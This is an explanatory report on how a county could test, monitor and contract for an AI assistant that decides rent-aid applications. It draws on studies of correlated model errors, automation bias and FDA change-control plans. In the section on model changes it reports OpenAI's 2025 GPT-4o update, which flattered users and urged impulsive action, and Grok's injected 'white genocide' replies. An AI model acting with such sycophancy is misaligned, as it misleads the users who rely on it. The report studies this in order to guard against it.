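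Comparing the AI with the median professional, as the FDA has suggested for some medical AI, avoids this problem because every buyer would use the same bar and one large study could serve them all. But an office whose staff are better than the median could end up worse off. If the median caseworker nationally wrongly denied 8% of eligible households, an assistant that wrongly denied 6% would pass, yet it would wrongly deny 120 more households a year than this county's staff do.

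An absolute limit suits harms that people won't accept however bad the present system is. Civil aviation has a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini equate this to about a 10% chance that a given critical system will cause even one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Rabanser and colleagues likewise keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because a good average can hide rare disasters. But an absolute limit can also keep a worse system in use. If the county insisted on a wrong-denial rate of 1% and rejected an assistant with a rate of 3%, its staff would continue making wrong denials at a rate of 5%.

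The county should probably require the assistant to wrongly deny eligible households at a lower rate than county staff do, and add absolute limits for mistakes that are hard to undo, such as a denial just before an eviction. If the county would tolerate at most 12 wrong denials a year among its 12,000 eligible households, the limit is 0.1%, and the assistant must get through 2,995 eligible test cases without an error.

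### Mistakes that every buyer shares

Even if the assistant and the staff each wrongly deny 5% of eligible households, the assistant may be more likely to deny the same households repeatedly. Suppose an eligible family moves twice and applies in three counties where clerks decide independently. Its chance of three wrong denials is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three counties instead use an assistant that can't read the family's type of payslip, the family will be wrongly denied all three times.

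Clerks' mistakes aren't fully independent either, since some files are hard for everybody, but a shared tool can concentrate mistakes further. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 3.4 million people whose applications went through one vendor, pymetrics, which scored them on online games. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got a "do not recommend" for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation of broader job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

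When the vendor ran a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so the rejected applicants were not simply unsuited to all work. The vendor also reused people's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could hurt an applicant's later applications.

The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment at 108 large US firms, where the rejections were consistent with each firm deciding independently. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters invented the applicants and made them about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, so human recruiters would also tend to reject some of the same people.

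#### Buying a different model

Buyers who choose different language models may still get the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If each firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none.

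Adding a second model as a checker has the same problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the joint rate is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the assistant and a checker each wrongly deny 5% of eligible households. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly deny the same household in 0.25% of cases, or 30 households a year. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, this would rise to about 1.7%, or 200 households a year. Comparing their decisions would not reveal these errors, because the two would agree.

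Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on true-or-false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. A more accurate checker is usually more useful than one from a different model family.

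Larger panels have also disappointed:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model managed 91%.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. This was over twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted.

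These tests used questions very different from rent-aid files, so the county would have to measure the overlap on its own cases. One advantage of shared errors is that correcting a fault in a shared model can help every buyer, whereas retraining one clerk helps only one office.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

Confirming a very low failure rate by testing can take too long to be practical, a problem aviation engineers faced long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years.

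The two NASA researchers did not find a way around this either. Fixing bugs as they appear leaves the rarest ones, which take longest to find. Having separate teams each write a version of the program helps less than it should, because experiments could not show that the versions fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how much confidence a clean record justifies. An observer who starts with no information and sees a system run for some period without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By the same reasoning, after 299 clean applications the county should give the assistant about a 2% chance of handling the next 12,000 without an error. A more optimistic forecast needs other evidence, such as a simple design or a long record with very similar systems.

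Later writers have qualified the result without overturning it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit and point out that cheap computers now make much longer simulated tests possible. They add that doubt then shifts to other things, such as whether the test's answer key is right.

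Butler and Finelli had conceded that testers can check slow systems if the tests run quickly. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would match the million years. The rent-aid assistant is closer to this case than to a flight computer, because it decides an application every 26 minutes on average but could work through a year's worth in much less than a year. The county can also accept a failure rate far higher than one in a billion.

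The hardest part for the county is establishing the correct decision for each application. If an expert takes half an hour per application, deciding 29,956 of them would take about eight years of full-time work. Experts also make mistakes. If they get 0.5% of the answers wrong, even a perfect assistant will seem to make five times as many errors as a 0.1% limit allows. Rechecking every disagreement corrects many of these errors, but misses cases where the expert and the assistant made the same mistake.

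A newer approach is to test more heavily the inputs most likely to cause failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems. Failures clustered heavily. In one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. By concentrating on such inputs and then correcting for the uneven sampling, they could estimate failure rates with up to 156 times fewer runs.

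This method needs inputs that a tester can vary systematically and answers that a computer can check, and rent-aid files have neither. It can also miss failures outside the places it searches. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a related method on computer code. Some estimates fell far below the true count where the search had found few of the kinds of failure that occurred. The county could still use the idea by writing extra test applications with odd pay periods, shared leases or missing pages. These would help it find faults, but it would need randomly drawn applications to learn how often those faults occur.

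## Whether test results hold when non-experts use the tool

Vendors usually test an assistant by giving it complete files and scoring its answers. In ordinary use, someone with no training decides what to tell the assistant, and someone else may decide what to do with its reply. Either person can introduce errors or correct the assistant's. Buyers therefore need to test the assistant together with the people who will use it, because their combined accuracy can be very different from the assistant's alone.

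### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a large randomised test of this in medicine, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

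The Oxford team then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each person handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

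| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People who used an AI model were significantly worse than the control group at naming a condition, and no better at choosing what to do. The control group's figures come from *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* by heise online.

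People sometimes left out information when they described the problem. In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66–73% of the time. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the person's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in seven of those the person supplied more later. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

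People also missed correct conditions when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Two tests without real users would not have shown a buyer how poorly people did with the models. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. The team also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they struggled with different scenarios than real people did. So if the rent-aid vendor reports results from simulated applicants, the county still won't know how real applicants would do.

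The participants were paid £2.25 to act out somebody else's illness. A person with a real headache might try harder, or might be frightened and describe it less clearly.

### Newer models

The trial ran in 2024, and current models are far more capable. No published trial seems to have repeated it with them, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. A Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared people using the DeepSeek model with people using a search engine. According to its registry record, it enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be public. A trial in Lahore, *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is testing an interface that asks questions before it gives advice. It still uses GPT-4o, is limited to 220 people and runs until July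 2027.

Poor descriptions are probably the easier problem to fix. Doctors ask for the facts they need rather than waiting for patients to volunteer them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone for 66 of 80 new patients.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same habit. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, most of whom had real symptoms to report, to five versions of a Google model. One let the user lead the conversation, and four interviewed the user first. Among users who later reported a doctor's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate at including that diagnosis in their top five. However, the researchers scored the model's list, not what people did after reading it,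 so the study doesn't measure the second loss.

Newer products can also be swayed by how people describe a case. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. When a description included relatives or friends playing the symptoms down, the product's advice on borderline cases often changed, usually towards less urgent care. The product also recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, so part of the problem was the tool itself.

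The gap between a model's own results and those of non-experts using it varies by task, so a buyer can't assume that a gap measured on one task applies to another. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models raised beginners' accuracy on hard biology questions from about 5% to over 17%, and the beginners often came close to the models' own scores or beat them. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), where beginners worked in a real laboratory, models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The paper suggests that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

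### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse. One experiment with the same AI accuracy on two tasks shows both patterns:

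| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, in October 2026, for which AI agents found and read 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, although this finding is exploratory. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

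Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so a vendor can easily find studies in which staff with AI beat staff without it, which is the more flattering comparison. The county should test its caseworkers, the assistant, and the two together on the same files. If the assistant alone does best, the county needs some other reason to have caseworkers review its work, such as catching rare but serious mistakes.

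### How often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a tool's output and to discount information that contradicts it. Its size varies widely between experiments.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test with 46 physicians. Each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

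In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 cases, or 65%. When they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept the right one in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that adding citations, which vendors often sell as a safeguard, can also make a mistake more persuasive.

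A buyer should check which decisions a reported rate of automation bias covers. The physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 17 of those 48 cases (35%), but those 17 are only 2% of all 736 decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% among medical experts estimating how much of a tissue sample was tumour. That rate is 38 of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't mean the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. Time pressure didn't change the rate, but it made the mistakes larger.

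*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

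Other evidence is more favorable to reviewers. Many experiments that find automation bias use online workers with no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found much weaker bias, or none, where experts did tasks from their own work. The county's caseworkers would also be experts doing their own work, but so were the radiologists. A caseworker can also phone a landlord to ask about an odd lease, which the assistant can't do.

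### Testing the claim that "a human makes the final decision"

Suppose the assistant alone would wrongly deny 3% of eligible households, or 360 a year, and caseworkers check every proposed denial. If they catch 65% of the wrong ones, 126 households still lose their aid, compared with 234 if they catch 35%. Review helps in both cases, but the county learns very little from being assured that a human decides, since that is true in both. Caseworkers can also introduce errors. If they reverse 2% of the assistant's 7,700 correct denials, the county will pay about 150 ineligible households.

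The assurance means little unless the reviewer has enough time for each file. Spending half an hour on each of some 8,000 proposed denials would take about 4,000 hours a year, more than two full-time caseworkers could work. If the county pays for only one, each file gets about 13 minutes. A county that bought the assistant to save on staff will be tempted to allow even less time.

The reviewer also needs the original documents, because the assistant's summary may leave out the payslip it misread. Ideally, caseworkers would record their own decision before seeing the assistant's, as Chanda's physicians did. That would use up most of the time the assistant saves, but the county could do it for a sample of cases.

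Reviewers need authority to overrule the assistant without penalty. If caseworkers can accept a denial with one click but need a form and a supervisor's signature to reverse it, they will probably reverse fewer denials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

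Finally, the county needs a record of every override, with the reason and whether it later proved right. The override rate alone is ambiguous. In the example, caseworkers who never reversed a correct denial would reverse 4.5% of proposed denials if they caught every wrong one, and 1.6% if they caught 35% of them. But a 1.6% rate could also come from caseworkers who made no mistakes while checking a more accurate assistant.

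The county can tell these apart by planting errors. It could take 100 files that experts have already judged eligible, set the assistant's recommendation to "deny", and mix them into the ordinary queue over several months. It would have to keep the results from reaching real households. If caseworkers caught 65 of the 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 55% to 74%. Planting some correct denials as well would show how often caseworkers reverse a correct recommendation.

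The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, such as reading a fortnightly payslip as a monthly one. They should also be rare, because reviewers who see 12 wrong suggestions in 40 may stay more alert than those who see one in 20. Laws requiring human oversight generally don't set the share of errors reviewers must catch, so the county has to set it. A vendor can supply results from other offices, but those results depend on the offices' staff and workloads.

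### The non-expert who sets the tool up

The deployer may also be a non-expert, perhaps an official in the county's IT office. The deployer writes the assistant's instructions, connects it to documents and sets its thresholds. A mistake in this work can affect thousands of cases, whereas a user's mistake usually affects one.

Changing an AI tool's instructions can invalidate a vendor's test result even if the model stays the same. In the *SymptomAI* trial, the better versions differed from the worst only in how the researchers told the model to run the conversation. Suppose the rent-aid vendor tested its assistant with an instruction to request missing documents, but the county's official tells it to deny incomplete applications. If 5% of eligible households leave something out, the assistant will wrongly deny 600 of them a year, as many as the staff do now.

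Connecting the wrong documents is just as easy. If the official uploads last year's handbook, in which the income limit is $3,800 a month instead of $4,000, the assistant will deny every household with an income between the two limits. It will cite the handbook accurately, and a caseworker who sees a supporting source may well accept the denial. Buyers should check whether a vendor's accuracy figure leaves out cases where the documents didn't contain enough evidence. When Chanda and colleagues measured how much their search tool improved various models, they used only the 45% of benchmark questions for which the tool had found enough evidence.

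The confidence threshold determines which cases the assistant handles alone. Suppose it settles the 14,000 applications a year on which its confidence is at least 90%, and gets 1% of them wrong. If the official lowers the threshold to 70% to shorten the queue, the assistant also settles 4,000 harder applications and gets 10% of those wrong. Its errors rise from 140 to 540 a year, and its error rate triples to 3%. The police customer of Amazon's face recognition service made a similar mistake by leaving the threshold at its default.

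*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 comparison that included GPT-5.5, limits its findings to the prompts, configurations and interfaces it tested. The FDA's August paper also includes a changed prompt among the ways a device can change after it goes on sale, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

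Usability testing of medical devices is a good model for what buyers should demand. The manufacturer identifies the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm, then watches people like the intended users attempt those tasks with the final product in realistic conditions. Observers record mistakes and near misses, and ask what caused them. UpDoc's maker submitted studies of this kind.

The FDA's guidance on human factors suggests testing at least 15 people from each group of users. That is enough to find common problems but not to measure how often they occur. If one user in ten makes a particular mistake, there is about a 79% chance that at least one person in a group of 15 will make it. If one in fifty makes it, the chance is about 26%.

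For the rent-aid assistant, the groups would be applicants, caseworkers and the officials who set it up. Vendors may well forget the officials, because their own engineers usually configure the system for a test. The county could ask the vendor to give 15 officials from different counties the manual and a set of rent-aid rules, let them set up the assistant without help, and run the same test applications through each version. If the vendor's set-up scores 97% and the officials' set-ups average 90%, the county should plan on 90%, or pay the vendor to configure the assistant and lock the settings that matter.

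## How evidence goes out of date when the model changes

Even if the county locks every setting, its test results describe the assistant as it was on the day of the test. The model, the software that runs it, the buyer's configuration, and the applications themselves can all change afterwards.

### Four ways a tested system can change

**The developer changes the model.** On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version's responses flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

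OpenAI's standard tests of the update before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and released the update anyway. It later concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had probably combined to cause the sycophancy. One was training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreement.

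A new version can pass all the old tests and still have a new fault. A more agreeable rent-aid assistant might accept a tenant's argument that a second job shouldn't count as income. The county would catch this only if some of its test files contained such arguments.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in under a year, all under the same name. If a vendor reports only that it "tested with GPT-4o", a buyer can't tell which version it tested.

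**The serving software changes.** Developers run their models on software that handles requests and returns answers, and a fault in that software can make the answers worse. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) describes two bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models. The first affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and got worse from 29 August. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and two other models from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic said that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand, and that users' reports helped it find the bugs. The bugs also affected businesses that build products on Claude, so a vendor could have used the same named model throughout and still received worse answers for a month.

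**The buyer changes the configuration.** In May 2025 somebody edited the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. Grok then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI was both the developer and the operator, but a customer who can edit a tool's instructions could cause a similar failure. OpenAI's Sunday-night fix was also an edit to a model's instructions, made to improve its behavior.

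**The cases change.** In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alarm because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and caused too many false alarms. For the county, the equivalent might be a factory closure that brings in hundreds of applicants with severance pay, when few of its test files included any.

### Approving changes in advance

A US medical device maker normally has to file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That process is slow for software that a company wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress added a faster option (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). The FDA can approve a **predetermined change control plan** together with the device, and the company can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

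The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- the methods the company will use to develop, test and release the change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Under the December 2024 version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the company sets its pass marks in advance and should propose a limited number of specific changes that it can verify and validate. If a retrained version misses its pass mark, the company can't use the plan to release it. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

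Congress also requires a company that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one later changed under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small updates could lower the standard for later devices.

The county could put a similar plan in its contract. For example, the vendor could switch to a newer version of the model if it wrongly denied no more than 3 of 773 fresh applications from eligible households, which would show a wrong-denial rate below 1%. The county would choose experts to decide the right answers. If the new version failed, the old one would stay in use.

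### What UpDoc's maker may change

UpDoc, the insulin app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, has such a plan. The FDA's public summary refers to six categories of change but lists five:

| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | The default blood sugar target, the number of readings averaged, the highest dose a clinician can set, what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar |
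| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, dose ranges that follow updated guidelines |
| Dosing features | Doses based on carbohydrates in a meal, sliding scales |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin, a new layout for clinicians |
| Ways of entering data | Apple's health app, new glucose monitors, voice commands |

Each change must pass all of the company's automated tests. Clinical experts review it, and the company studies how people use it when the risk justifies a study. Imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly, and the company must tell patients and clinicians what has changed.

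The dosing logic must also stay deterministic, and the company may not alter the core clinical decision-making. The plan allows new dosing features, so some formulas may change, but a tester can still work out the correct dose for each test case and check that the software gives it.

A 100% pass rate is less informative for the conversational part of the app. If UpDoc recorded 200 spoken readings in Mandarin without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

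The listed changes don't include a new language model. The FDA (2025) explained in its clearance letter that the company needs a new submission for any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new model that misrecorded more blood sugar readings could cause wrong doses, though UpDoc's maker might argue that the change would leave the dosing software untouched.

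### When another company controls the model

UpDoc's maker decides when to add a new insulin and can hold back the update until it passes its tests. A vendor that uses another company's model can't describe a change that the developer hasn't planned yet, or test a new version before it takes effect if the developer replaces the old one without warning.

A medical device maker is still responsible for how its product performs. In its 2024 background paper, the FDA warned that changes to the data behind a general-purpose model could bias a device or affect its intended use. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any AI device with an "unlocked" model, one that keeps learning after release.

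One option in the FDA's August 2026 paper is to base the plan on results and repeat the original tests whenever the model changes. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering requirements that range from keeping internal records of a change to getting FDA authorisation first. The FDA also asks how device makers should detect changes by model developers, and Covington notes that contracts and technical controls are among the possibilities. Lenz points out that under the present quality rules, a design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative AI device can get worse without any distinct change to trigger a test.

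Repeating the original tests would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because OpenAI's tests didn't measure it. The county could also run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 recent applications and have experts read every file on which the versions disagree. If the versions disagreed on 3%, the experts would have 30 files to read, which would take about 15 hours at half an hour each. Where the versions agree, the new one may have repeated an old error, but it hasn't introduced a new one. This comparison takes much less work than a full test, but it works only if the old version is still available.

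### Fixed versions and notice

Developers often let business customers **pin** a model, which means choosing a fixed version, usually labelled with a date, instead of a name that always leads to the latest version. OpenAI, for example, offered versions of GPT-4o dated May, August and November 2024. A vendor that had pinned one of these would probably have avoided the April 2025 update. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes with their model suppliers.

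Pinning doesn't protect against faults in the serving software, as Anthropic's customers found, and it works only until the developer retires the pinned version. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Retirement terms differ between developers and can change, so the county should ask the vendor to attach the current terms to the contract.

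Sixty days may be too short. If an expert needs half an hour per file, deciding 773 fresh applications would take about 390 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work. The county would need two experts, or a stock of applications whose correct answers experts had already determined. The vendor would also need time to adapt its instructions to the new model.

The county should add several terms of its own:

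- The vendor states the exact model version, instructions and settings, and changes none of them without the county's written consent.
- It passes on any retirement notice at once, and keeps the old version running until the new one has passed.
- It reports faults at the developer within a few days, including the dates and the share of requests affected.
- It records the version and settings behind every decision.

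The last term lets the county find the decisions that a fault may have affected. If the assistant had run on Claude Sonnet 4 during the first bug, the county would have had about 1,700 applications that might need checking. The vendor can't promise much that the developer hasn't promised the vendor, so the county should also ask to see the vendor's agreement with the developer.

### How long it takes to notice a change

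The county can run two kinds of checks. The first is to rerun a fixed set of old applications every night and count how many decisions change. Innolitics proposed this to the FDA in 2024 as a way to detect when a supplier changes its model without notice. It needs no new expert work because experts have already determined the correct decisions. The second is to have experts re-decide a random sample of new applications each week, which is slower but also detects changes in the applications themselves.

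| What changes | Does pinning prevent it? | Do nightly reruns reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Yes, until the developer retires the version | Usually |
| The serving software | No | Often, but they can miss a fault that affects few requests |
| The configuration | No | Usually, if the reruns use the live settings |
| The cases | No | No |

Bank regulators already expect ongoing monitoring, and the FDA is considering accepting less evidence before sale in return for more monitoring afterward. The value of that trade depends on how quickly monitoring finds a problem.

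Suppose the assistant got 2% of decisions wrong in its original test, and the county wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. Experts audit 50 random applications a week. In a **sequential test**, they update a running score after each case and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The score starts at zero. Each wrong decision adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.693, and each correct one adds ln(0.96/0.98), or −0.0206, so one mistake cancels out about 34 correct decisions.

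The county raises an alarm if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77. If the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56, the county concludes that the rate is still 2% and resets the score to zero. With these limits, each run of the test has about a 5% chance of raising an alarm if the rate is still 2%, and about an 80% chance if it has reached 4%.

At a 4% error rate, the score rises by about 0.0079 per case. The average final score is 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56, or about 1.91, so a run takes about 1.91/0.0079 ≈ 240 cases, or about five weeks of audits. A test with a fixed sample size would need about 390 cases.

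The average wait for an alarm is a little longer, about 300 cases or six weeks, because one run in five misses the rise and the county has to start again. If the error rate stays at 2%, the county will complete about 12 runs a year and have nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm in that time.

The county decides about 385 applications a week. In five weeks the assistant would make about 1,900 decisions and get 77 wrong, 38 more than at the old rate. In six weeks it would make about 46 extra mistakes. The number of audits needed to get the alarm doesn't depend on how many decisions an office makes, so a state agency with a million applications a year that also audited 50 a week would make about 2,300 extra mistakes in six weeks. It should audit far more cases each week. With 300 a week, it would usually get the alarm in about a week, and the audits would take 150 hours of expert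 time.

A buyer can also reduce the number of audits it needs by choosing which cases to audit. If the county mainly fears wrong denials, it should audit denied applications. Suppose the assistant wrongly denies 3% of eligible households and this doubles to 6%. The test would take about 120 cases on average if the county sampled only denied applications, compared with about 270 if it sampled from all applications.

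### When to suspend the assistant

UpDoc has a stopping rule for individual patients. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, according to the company's summary in the FDA's clearance file. The county could send any application with an unfamiliar document to a caseworker.

Deciding when to suspend the whole assistant is harder. If its error rate has risen from 2% to 4% but the staff get 5% of the same decisions wrong, suspending it would lead to more mistakes. However, an alarm shows only that the error rate has probably risen, and the new rate may be well above 4%. An early alarm suggests a larger rise. At a 10% error rate, the county would typically get an alarm in little more than a week.

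A sensible first step after an alarm is to stop the assistant from denying applications but let it keep approving them. Caseworkers would then decide the roughly 155 denials it proposes each week, which would occupy two of them full time at half an hour per case. The county can do this only if it has kept enough trained staff, and it should include their cost when it calculates what the assistant saves. If the audits show that wrong approvals have also risen, staff should take over approvals too.

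The county should suspend denials at once, without waiting for a statistical alarm, if the vendor can't say which version is running, if the model has changed without a new test, or if many more nightly reruns than usual give a different result. It should do the same after a single mistake of a kind it has decided it can't accept, such as denying a family days before an eviction because the assistant misread a court date.

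The county should write these rules before the assistant goes live and give the power to suspend it to an official whose budget doesn't depend on the savings. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts because the numbers looked good, and managers pleased with a shorter queue may make the same mistake. The county also needs to be able to switch the assistant off without outside help. OpenAI took about a day to restore its own model, and a county that has to go through a vendor and a developer could wait much longer.

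Before the assistant is restarted, the vendor should find the cause, and the assistant should pass its original test again, with new cases added to cover the fault. Staff should also re-decide denials made since the fault began, or since the last clean check if that date is unknown. Otherwise, families whom the assistant wrongly denied before the alarm would still have to appeal to get their rent aid.

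## What a vendor can credibly show

The county would rather learn about an assistant's faults before signing a contract than after an alarm. The vendor usually knows more about these faults because it has run the assistant on many more files. But it has little reason to volunteer bad news, and it can make the same claims in a brochure whether the assistant is good or poor.

### The economics of hidden quality

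The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how this problem can ruin a market, using second-hand cars as his main example. Suppose half the vendors of rent-aid assistants have a good product, worth $600,000 a year to the county, and half have a bad one, worth $200,000. If the county can't tell them apart, it will pay at most the average, $400,000. Good vendors that spend $450,000 a year on a better model and careful testing can't sell at that price, so they leave the market. The county then knows that only bad assistants remain and won't pay more than $200,000. Both the county and the good vendors lose a deal that would have benefited them.

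A good seller can escape by giving evidence that would cost a bad seller more, as Michael Spence argued in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In Spence's example, able people find it easier to get a degree, so employers can infer ability from the degree even if the courses taught nothing useful. The difference in cost is what makes the signal work. A vendor that spends $100,000 on a trade-fair stand shows only that it had $100,000, since a bad vendor would pay the same. (Lavish advertising can signal quality if customers soon notice a bad product and stop buying it, but a county might not notice wrong denials for years.)

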